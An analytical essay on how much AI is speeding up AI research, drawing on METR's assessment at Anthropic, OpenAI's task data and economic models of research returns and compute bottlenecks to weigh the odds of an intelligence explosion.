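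CBO's forecast of a 1% gain over ten years requires much stronger limits than this. Under the weak-link formula, the economy would gain that much if AI became vastly productive at 1% of the economy's tasks and did nothing for the other 99%, or if it cut costs by 20% on 5% of tasks. Weak links alone could not keep the gain that small, though slow adoption could.

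## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Any view of self-improvement has to be consistent with how much AI helps researchers today. A laboratory can ask its staff how much faster they work, or count the tasks that AI finishes alone, but a forecaster can't tell from either whether the models are improving faster than before. METR tried to measure that directly at Anthropic.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

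METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of their summary. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures for its training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. They also saw how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become over time, how much code people were merging, and how much each team thought AI was helping. They interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what it saw and METR's remark that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases.

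METR wrote about 100 pages. Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, then removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the same reason in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and added that the material was commercially sensitive. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though by how much is hard to determine exactly.

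Readers therefore have to take a lot on trust. This matters more because METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the team had some internal disagreements. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models, and it can't do this kind of work without their cooperation.

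The report's writers hadn't expected its result, which counts in its favour. They thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and much of AI progress comes from bigger training runs. Zvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who has written a lot about this question, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Twice the earlier pace

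METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR writes that "Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year" as in the two years before.

The recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (dprkay, 2026). This implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year.

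In their own judgement, METR's staff round the figure to "around twice" and say they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval covers only the noise within one method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. A figure of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic made about 13 months' worth of progress in the past year, while 2.9 would mean nearly three years' worth.

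The estimate depends heavily on the unreleased models. Anthropic finished training the recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, at different times: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi thinks that without these models, someone could still argue that Anthropic's models took one step up with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise improved at the usual rate.

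A one-time jump in scores can look like a faster pace of progress. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another seven. Scores rise by 22 points that year, about 1.5 times the normal pace, even though the underlying rate is the same before and after the jump. But the newer internal models' scores kept rising faster than the old trend, which a single jump can't explain.

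dprkay redrew METR's chart with a step and a smaller acceleration, and found that it matched the data quite well with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This is one person's informal chart, made with Claude's help, but someone who accepts all of METR's public data can still reasonably prefer 1.6 over 1.9.

METR also gives reasons its figure could be too high. The AECI mostly covers "well-specified" tasks, which a computer or another model can grade, so the acceleration might not extend to messier work. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent pace look better by comparison. But the figure could also be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again and that the AECI sometimes misses improvements that matter in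 real use.

### How much of it comes from AI

Models usually improve because training runs get bigger, so METR checked that explanation first. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs may still be getting bigger, but if they are growing at the same rate as before, they add the same number of points a year as before, and the extra 14 points must come from something else.

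The change METR was looking for is roughly what Anthropic would get from three extra doublings of training compute a year, if each doubling adds about 4.5 points to the AECI, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for the public index. Three extra doublings would multiply the company's usual annual growth factor for compute by eight, an increase that would be hard to miss in its own records.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's reasons are redacted, according to Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full report. The staff told METR that AI helps mostly by assisting people rather than working alone, though METR saw some signs that AI's fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

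The simplest way to interpret the 80% is as AI's share of the increase in pace. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. On this reading, AI alone raises the pace to 1.72, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used in their forecasts. Of the 29 points a year, Anthropic would have gained about 15 at its old pace, while AI adds about 11 and everything else adds about three.

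But causes in research often multiply instead of adding up. If AI makes researchers faster and a new training method makes each experiment more useful, the total gain is the product of the two. Attributing 80% of the increase to AI on a logarithmic scale gives AI a factor of 1.67 and everything else a factor of 1.14, which multiply to 1.9. A forecaster might instead ask how much slower Anthropic would be if it lost its AI tomorrow. Under the first division, which adds the contributions, the pace would drop from 1.9 to 1.18, so AI makes the laboratory 1.61 times as fast as it would be without it.

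The table repeats this for other estimates of the overall pace.

| Overall pace compared with before October 2025 | AI's part, if causes add | AI's part, if causes multiply | Pace with AI compared with losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 1.61 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.41 | 2.14 |

The choice of reading matters much less than the uncertainty about the overall pace. A bigger problem is that the 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025, while the 80% applies to the acceleration now. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If AI's share rose steadily from 20% to 80% during the year, it averaged only 50%, and AI alone would have raised the average pace to 1.45.

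The comparison also leaves out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.

### Chips for testing ideas

METR ruled out training compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that experiment compute explains a good part of what METR credits to AI. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so a sensible company gives them more chips to test them with. He borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

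software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI triples what researchers get done and the company also triples their experiment compute, software progress triples. The extra labour alone would make it only 1.8 times as fast, so on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of the increase. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's own conclusion that AI's share is below half. He says that conclusion doesn't depend on this particular formula.

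For a forecast, it matters whether the acceleration comes from AI making researchers faster or from more chips, even if AI is the reason Anthropic bought the chips and so arguably caused both. AI that makes researchers faster can keep doing so without further spending, but the acceleration from chips lasts only as long as the company can keep buying them. Tadepalli's argument also relies on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of what it did.

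### Did Anthropic just catch up?

The acceleration might have little to do with AI helping researchers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread dating from 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar acceleration a year earlier. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast around the middle or end of 2024, when it introduced models with large-scale reasoning training. Nobody credited AI coding assistants then, because they weren't good enough.

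Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster in 2024, but they did in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models in the industry should now be improving about four times as fast as they were before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once. Anthropic's acceleration could have come later because it started to get the full benefit of reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

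Epoch AI found that this kind of training coincided with faster progress on three of its four measures. On those three, the best fit was a separate line for reasoning models, which jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that laboratories changed several things in the same few months, including how much computation models used to answer, so it can't say which change was responsible.

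The explanation also fits two of METR's own findings, that other causes were important in late 2025 and that the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. It fits less well with METR's conclusion that AI is now the main cause and that its contribution has grown over time. METR's staff had data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning when they reached that conclusion, so they could check this explanation in a way that outsiders can't.

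The two explanations could easily apply to different months. Reasoning training might have started the acceleration in 2025, with AI assistance becoming the main cause as the models improved. In that case, the 1.9 figure is a fair measure of Anthropic's current speedup but doesn't show well how strong the feedback loop is.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's published estimates rose quickly during the autumn. In its August risk report, the company said AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card (the technical document released with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate in the system card for a Haiku model was about 1.7 times. Research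 may not have sped up as much in a few weeks as these figures suggest, because an estimate based on a few recent models can change a lot when the next one arrives.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the August report's claims with access to a private version of the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. If they had, the large speed-up began before Anthropic was ready to say so.

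The risk from automated AI research has become harder to judge, partly because evaluators are running out of hard tests. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company kept its rating of "low" for this risk, but with less conviction than before because models now score near the top of its best task-based tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that METR has the same difficulty with public models.

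According to Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, with a person supervising. If that means 26% of the hours, and people no longer spend any time on that work, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/0.74, or 1.35 times. Supervision takes some time, so the real speed-up would be lower. Most of a doubling in speed therefore has to come from AI helping with the other 74%, which agrees with what the staff told METR.

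The index could soon become more important. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work was.

Another measure is the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. From this increase, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive overall under every standard economic model he tried.

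In a simple model, eight times as much code can produce only twice as much research. Suppose coding has a weight of one third in producing research, and everything else, such as reading results and deciding what to try, has a weight of two thirds. Multiplying the code by eight then multiplies the research by the cube root of eight, which is two. If coding had a weight of one half, the research would be multiplied by 2.8.

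Kwa assumes that each line of code is as useful as a line was before 2025, which may overstate the usefulness of newer code. AI can write long programs where a person would have written short ones, and when code takes little effort to produce, people ask for programs they would never have bothered to write. He presents the result as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree with it.

McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned in the coming weeks to publish its own analysis of its pace of progress. The company had said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Cotra thinks it has already met that threshold.

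### OpenAI's record of real tasks

OpenAI's figures for real research tasks are closer to a direct record of the work AI does. AI's unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, with wide differences between kinds of work.

An increase like this can save more time than it seems to. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and explaining it to the AI and checking the result takes half an hour. If the AI fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a 23% success rate, the average task takes 2.8 hours, so the researcher works only about 7% faster, because explaining and checking use up most of the time the AI saves. Doubling the success rate to 46% cuts the average to 2.1 hours, which makes the researcher about 42% faster. At 80%, the average would be 1.1 hours, and the researcher would work 2.7 times as fast.

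Naam reads OpenAI's data less favourably. He finds that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend predicted. Both findings can be true, because AI can go from failing at most long tasks to completing nearly half of them without getting close to 80% on any. A 46% success rate already saves time for a researcher who checks everything anyway, but a company that wants AI to work unsupervised may need 80% or more.

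OpenAI's figures are better than Anthropic's in one respect, because they describe work that researchers needed done rather than test problems. Naam says he uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't released anything as detailed. But OpenAI hasn't opened its records to an investigation like METR's at Anthropic, so the data can't show how much faster its models are improving because of this work.

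### Twelve times as productive

In informal Slack polls cited in METR's assessment, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said that on average it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

One very high answer can raise an average like this far above the typical answer. If nine people say that AI makes them three times as productive and a tenth person says 93 times, the average is 12. The mean has exceeded the median before. According to a forum comment by wunan, the heaviest users of AI reported a median gain of two times and a mean of more than three for an earlier Anthropic system card, though wunan didn't believe either figure.

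The question is also ambiguous, because people with a fast assistant take on different work. Someone who used to draw one chart a day and now has AI draw 12 might honestly report a twelvefold gain. But the other 11 charts were presumably not worth drawing before, so the gain in useful research is much smaller. People could also understate the gain if AI lets them run an important experiment that they couldn't have managed without it.

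The usual reason for distrusting self-reported gains from AI is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers brought tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, yet they believed that it was helping.

The trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, because the tools are much better than they were in early 2025. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but it ran into problems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join. Some developers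 now ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long they spent on each task.

Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR (2026) that they chose not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR therefore thinks its new estimate is probably too low.

For example, suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts half of them to 15 minutes but doesn't speed up the rest. With AI, the developer finishes all 100 in 62.5 hours, which is 1.6 times as fast. But if the developer keeps 40 of the 50 tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the remaining 60 tasks take 52.5 hours with AI, and researchers measure a speed-up of only 1.14 times instead of 1.6.

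The best kind of experiment has therefore become hard to run just when the answer matters most, and most of the remaining evidence is self-assessment. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on such evidence, saying that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before AI could do all the research. The autumn figures have made that criticism more plausible.

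### Putting the numbers on one scale

Many of these figures seem to conflict because some measure how much faster people work and others measure how much faster the models improve, which is a much smaller gain. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives an earlier example, in which engineers work 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Its author thinks algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

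With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, and 70% of progress coming from algorithms, a gain in labour of L times gives

overall pace = 0.3 + 0.7 × L^0.55

The 0.3 comes from bigger training runs, which still contribute at their old rate. This version also assumes that experiment compute grows as usual.

| Evidence | Gain in labour | Implied overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, low end | 1.4 | 1.1 |
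| Kwa's lower bound, and the high end of METR's survey | 2 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic staff using the best internal model | 12 | 3.0 |

AI would have to make researchers about 4.5 times as productive to produce the whole 1.9 on its own, and about 3.6 times as productive to produce the 1.72 that METR's 80% implies. The poll estimates are well above both. Cotra attributes the gap to the easier ideas running out. A simpler explanation is that people are overestimating the gain again. The formula can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and both are probably true to some extent.

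Extra chips would close the gap by lowering the productivity gain required. If experiment compute grew in step with AI's help, researchers would need to be only about 2.3 times as productive for Anthropic to reach 1.9 times its earlier pace. That 2.3 is barely above Kwa's lower bound, so one could accept that Anthropic has nearly doubled its pace without believing the polls. But much of the speedup would come from the extra chips.

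None of this requires AI to be a good researcher by itself. In the July 2026 experiment by Kirgis and co-authors, agents failed to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers, but they worked without people to choose the problem and notice bad data, as people do at Anthropic. McCandlish likewise reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The experiment is good evidence that AI research was not fully automated in mid-2026, but it is almost no evidence about how much AI helps a researcher who stays in charge.

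There is good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on tasks that are easy to grade, and that AI is a substantial part of the reason, but the size of its contribution is much less certain. If the overall pace is 1.4 times what it was and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI has raised the pace by about 20%. METR's central figures imply an increase of about 70% from AI, and METR doesn't rule out a larger one. These estimates are all for Anthropic, and its rivals may use AI less or benefit less from it.

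Even the higher figure describes a faster but steady pace. METR has found tentative signs that some growth rates rose again recently. These would matter far more if they held up, but one year of models is too little data to tell whether the pace has doubled and levelled off or is still rising.

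## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

AI research can keep accelerating only if AI's ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding more. Forecasters who expect a runaway loop and those who expect a weak one disagree mainly about two quantities. The first is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. The second is how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments.

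### Estimating the returns to research

Nobody can observe r directly, so economists infer it from the past growth of efficiency and research effort. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, rising effort must have just offset the rising difficulty of finding improvements. Cunningham and colleagues show that r is then one growth rate divided by the other:

r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in effort)

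For example, if effort doubles every year and efficiency quadruples, r is 2, because quadrupling is the same as doubling twice.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models, as well as the better-known estimate of threefold. Epoch AI considers tenfold growth possible. Staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and total effort may have grown faster because laboratories also bought chips. The table gives the value of r for each combination of efficiency growth and effort growth.

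| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly | r if effort grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Threefold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Tenfold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

A forecaster who knew that efficiency tripled every year would still need to know how fast effort had grown to tell whether r was above or below 1.

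In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made an early attempt to estimate r. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, summarise the result as showing that r may be above 1, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied by context. Later work hasn't narrowed the estimate much. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is nearly as wide as the table's, and Cunningham and colleagues simply use 1.

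Research effort is harder to measure than efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth of human researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI agents, weighting each by its share of research spending. Suppose staff double in a year, experiment compute quadruples and agent compute grows 20-fold. If the shares are 40%, 50% and 10%, effort grows about 3.6-fold, and a tripling of efficiency gives an r of 0.87. If the shares are instead 30%, 40% and 30%, effort grows 5.3-fold and r falls to 0.66. Outsiders have some idea of how much of a laboratory's compute goes to experiments, but they don't know how its research spending is divided among the three.

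The method also works only if growth has been steady. When a laboratory suddenly spends much more on research, efficiency takes time to respond, so the estimate of r is too low in the meantime. Estimates that include this year's surge in spending on agents could easily be too low for this reason.

### The rising price of progress

Economists have found in many industries that research gets harder as it advances. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economist Nicholas Bloom gives the example of computer chips, where doubling the density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

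Ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1, so the rising difficulty of chip research doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings. If density doubled about every two years, it doubled more than 20 times over the same four decades or so. That is roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of researchers, or an r of about five. Chip design didn't set off runaway growth because people still had to supply most of the research.

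The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) find a similar pattern in AI. According to Noahpinion's summary, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Garicano and Imas also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

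How much less likely an explosion becomes depends on how quickly the required effort rises. If r is 2, a laboratory that wants efficiency to keep doubling on schedule must spend about 41% more effort on each doubling than on the one before. If r is 1.2, it must spend 78% more, and if r is 1, twice as much. The required effort therefore rises even when AI researchers could set off an explosion, and the rise is decisive evidence against one only if each doubling takes more than twice as much effort as the last.

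Spending is also an imperfect measure of effort. If laboratories bid up salaries for the same few researchers, progress gets more expensive even if ideas are no harder to find. If chips get cheaper, each dollar buys more experiments, so effort can grow faster than spending. Garicano and Imas give a good reason to reject models in which research never gets harder, but hardly anyone who predicts runaway self-improvement relies on such a model. Eth and Davidson's argument, for example, already allows for rising difficulty.

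### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another. Economists use it to estimate how much more research a laboratory would do with ten times as many researchers and no more chips. If researchers became 10% more expensive relative to compute, the laboratory would use about 20% more compute per researcher with an elasticity of 2, and about 5% more with an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of zero, the mix wouldn't change, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

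Inputs are substitutes if their elasticity of substitution is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how much research effort rises when a laboratory adds labour but no compute, assuming that the two matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
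| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

Most models of self-improvement have assumed a value for the elasticity. Davidson and Houlden's formula sets it to exactly 1, as does the main model in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead leaves out labour, so algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute. In that model, time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of compute, and adding AI researchers without new chips would have no effect.

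Whitfill and Wu work out when software progress would become explosive if AI could do all the research and the supply of chips stayed fixed. If compute and labour are substitutes, r has to be above 1. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1, so with equal weights r has to be above 2. If they are complements, the fixed supply of chips eventually limits research effort, and progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu think that is fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

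One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips got much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. A laboratory that can easily replace researchers with compute should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. The laboratories did so, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58.

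Whitfill and Wu also measured compute by the number of large experiments a laboratory can run, because laboratories may need to test ideas on models close to the size of their best ones. If research compute and the size of a frontier training run both grow tenfold, a laboratory can do ten times as many calculations but no more near-frontier experiments. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper, yet laboratories didn't replace experiments with people. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

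The version that counts raw compute has better data. But adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that version were right.

The data can't settle this because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but the second version requires measuring that number. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much. The data also include only 27 observations, the headcounts mix researchers with product staff, and some pay figures come from job advertisements.

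The second version also assumes that the amount a researcher can learn from a small experiment is fixed. If AI became ten times better at predicting full-scale results from small tests, a laboratory could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. That would raise the ceiling even if the elasticity is zero. But small tests can be misleading, as Gundlach and colleagues' work on the transformer suggests.

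AI researchers' opinions slightly support the view that compute matters more. In a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents estimated how much progress the previous decade would have lost if each of five inputs had been halved. They thought progress would have suffered most from a smaller fall in computing costs, and least from reduced researcher effort or algorithmic progress. But suspiciously many answered 0% or 100%, so some probably misunderstood the question. The effect of halving the workforce is also a poor guide to the effect of multiplying it by a thousand.

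All these estimates treat better AI as a larger supply of the same labour, but it could also do work that AI couldn't do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two effects separately. In its model, technological progress increases the amount of AI research per chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. For example, if only people can do 20% of the tasks, and each 1% of progress cuts that share by 0.5%, the share falls to about 14% when the technology doubles. An r that counts only efficiency leaves out this second effect. But the model doesn't include experiment compute, so it can't show whether more capable AI would make up for a shortage of chips.

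### METR's search for bottlenecks

METR looked for limits of this kind at Anthropic. According to the extracts on thezvi, it saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold back further progress in the next 12 months. It also saw no strongly diminishing returns. METR therefore sees a significant risk that more capable models will accelerate progress further.

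METR isn't confident in this finding. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it may have missed important ones. Anthropic redacted this analysis too, so outsiders can't check it.

The finding is also narrower than it sounds. A shortage of experiment compute could waste most of the benefit of faster researchers without stopping progress. METR studied a company that keeps buying chips, whereas a software-only explosion has to work with the chips already there. *Iron Makes Iron* mentions critics who attribute Anthropic's progress to its spending on compute, which is growing even faster than its capabilities. If they are right, METR may have seen no bottleneck in experiment compute because Anthropic was paying to remove it.

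OpenAI's records are similarly ambiguous. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but by then researchers had better coding agents and more compute. OpenAI expects that compute could become a tighter limit as AI removes other bottlenecks.

Data could become a limit too. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI can generate its own training data fairly well in mathematics and code, where it can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Elsewhere, AI will probably need new methods that learn more from each example. Laboratories with plenty of researchers and chips could therefore still make slow progress in areas where answers are harder to check.

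### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

In November, OpenAI published a survey of what research staff would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the number of respondents as 101.

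If a team would give up 40% of its people to keep the agents, the agents must make the remaining 60% about as productive as the full team would be without them, which means multiplying their productivity by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. That is within the range of 1.4 to 2 that technical workers gave METR, and far below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's Slack polls. The real gain could be higher, because the staff may have been counting what colleagues contribute besides output, such as good ideas or knowledge of old code.

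The survey's answer about compute can't show whether compute and labour are substitutes. If agents provide a 1.7-fold gain and labour and compute matter equally, a team should be willing to give up about 29% of its compute at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 40% at 1, and 53% at 2.58. The actual answer, 30%, fits an elasticity of 0.5 almost exactly. But it fits an elasticity of 1 just as well if compute has a weight of 59% instead of 50%.

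A single trade of compute for agents shows only how much agents are worth compared with today's chips. To estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, OpenAI would need to repeat the question as agents improve. The share of compute that people offer should keep rising if the two are substitutes, but if they are strong complements it should stop rising once agents leave people waiting mainly for experiments.

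The survey question was also hypothetical, since nobody had to give up any chips, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey, that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions, applies here too. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports a smaller poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Both results are good evidence that staff find the agents valuable, but they don't show what would happen if a laboratory had a thousand times as many agents.

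Budget figures would help more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that laboratories report the share of their research spending that goes to compute, and describes this as highly feasible because they already track such costs. The figure would be useful here only if it separated compute used for experiments from compute used to run AI agents. Otherwise, a laboratory that replaced people with agents would look much like one that had bought more chips for experiments.

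### How far the estimates would have to move

The next table shows how high r must be for progress to sustain itself without more people or chips. It also shows how fast efficiency must have grown to imply that r, if research effort has tripled every year.

| Situation | r needed | Yearly efficiency growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research; compute and labour are substitutes | 1 | Threefold |
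| AI does all the research; elasticity of 1, equal weights | 2 | Ninefold |
| AI does all the research; compute and labour are complements | No value is enough while ideas get harder to find | None is enough |
| AI assists people, with Cunningham and colleagues' other inputs | 1.8 | Sevenfold |

If compute and labour are substitutes, small differences in efficiency growth can determine whether there is an explosion. Growth of 2.5-fold a year gives an r of 0.83 and a slowdown, while Amodei's guess of fourfold gives 1.26 and an explosion. With an elasticity of 1, only the high published estimates would allow an explosion. Closing Naam's gap of five to ten times through r alone, starting from an r of 1, would require efficiency to grow at least 240-fold a year. That is beyond any of these estimates, so the loop would have to get stronger in some other way, such as AI taking over more of the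 research.

Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 already accounts for fixed compute, so progress would stop accelerating if the true value were only a sixth lower. Under their formula, with equal weights, 1.2 corresponds to an r of about 2.4 when compute grows along with labour. That is more than twice the value Cunningham and colleagues use, and this gap accounts for much of the difference between the two sides.

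Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity depends far more on which of their two versions is used than on statistical noise. Even with the larger of the two standard errors they report for each estimate, 2.58 would have to fall by about 2.4 standard errors to cross 1, and −0.10 would have to rise by about 2.6. Better data on research compute could move either estimate much further than that.

An economic forecast depends more on whether the elasticity is close to 1 or close to zero than on whether it is just above or just below 1. At 0.5, unlimited AI researchers could at most double research effort, which would initially make software improve about 52% faster (with λ at 0.6, as before). An endless explosion is impossible at either 0.5 or 0.9, but at 0.9 a millionfold increase in labour would raise research effort almost 90-fold, and software would initially improve about 15 times as fast.

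## What would count as a qualitative jump in capability

Nobody can measure the returns to research well, so many people watch for a sudden jump in what AI can do, which would be a more visible sign of an intelligence explosion. They use "jump" to mean at least four things, which would change a forecast in very different ways.

If scores have been rising by 15 points a year and a new model scores six points above the trend, it has arrived about five months early. If later models then improve at the old rate, the jump is only a level effect.

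In a trend break, the slope changes and stays changed. At first, a break looks the same as one unusually good model. Suppose the slope doubles from 15 to 30 points a year. After four months, the best model is five points above the old trend, as it would be after a one-off gain of five points. After eight months, the two cases differ by five points, but Epoch AI's scores for the best recent models are uncertain by about three points either way. It therefore takes most of a year of new models to tell a trend break from one unusually good model.

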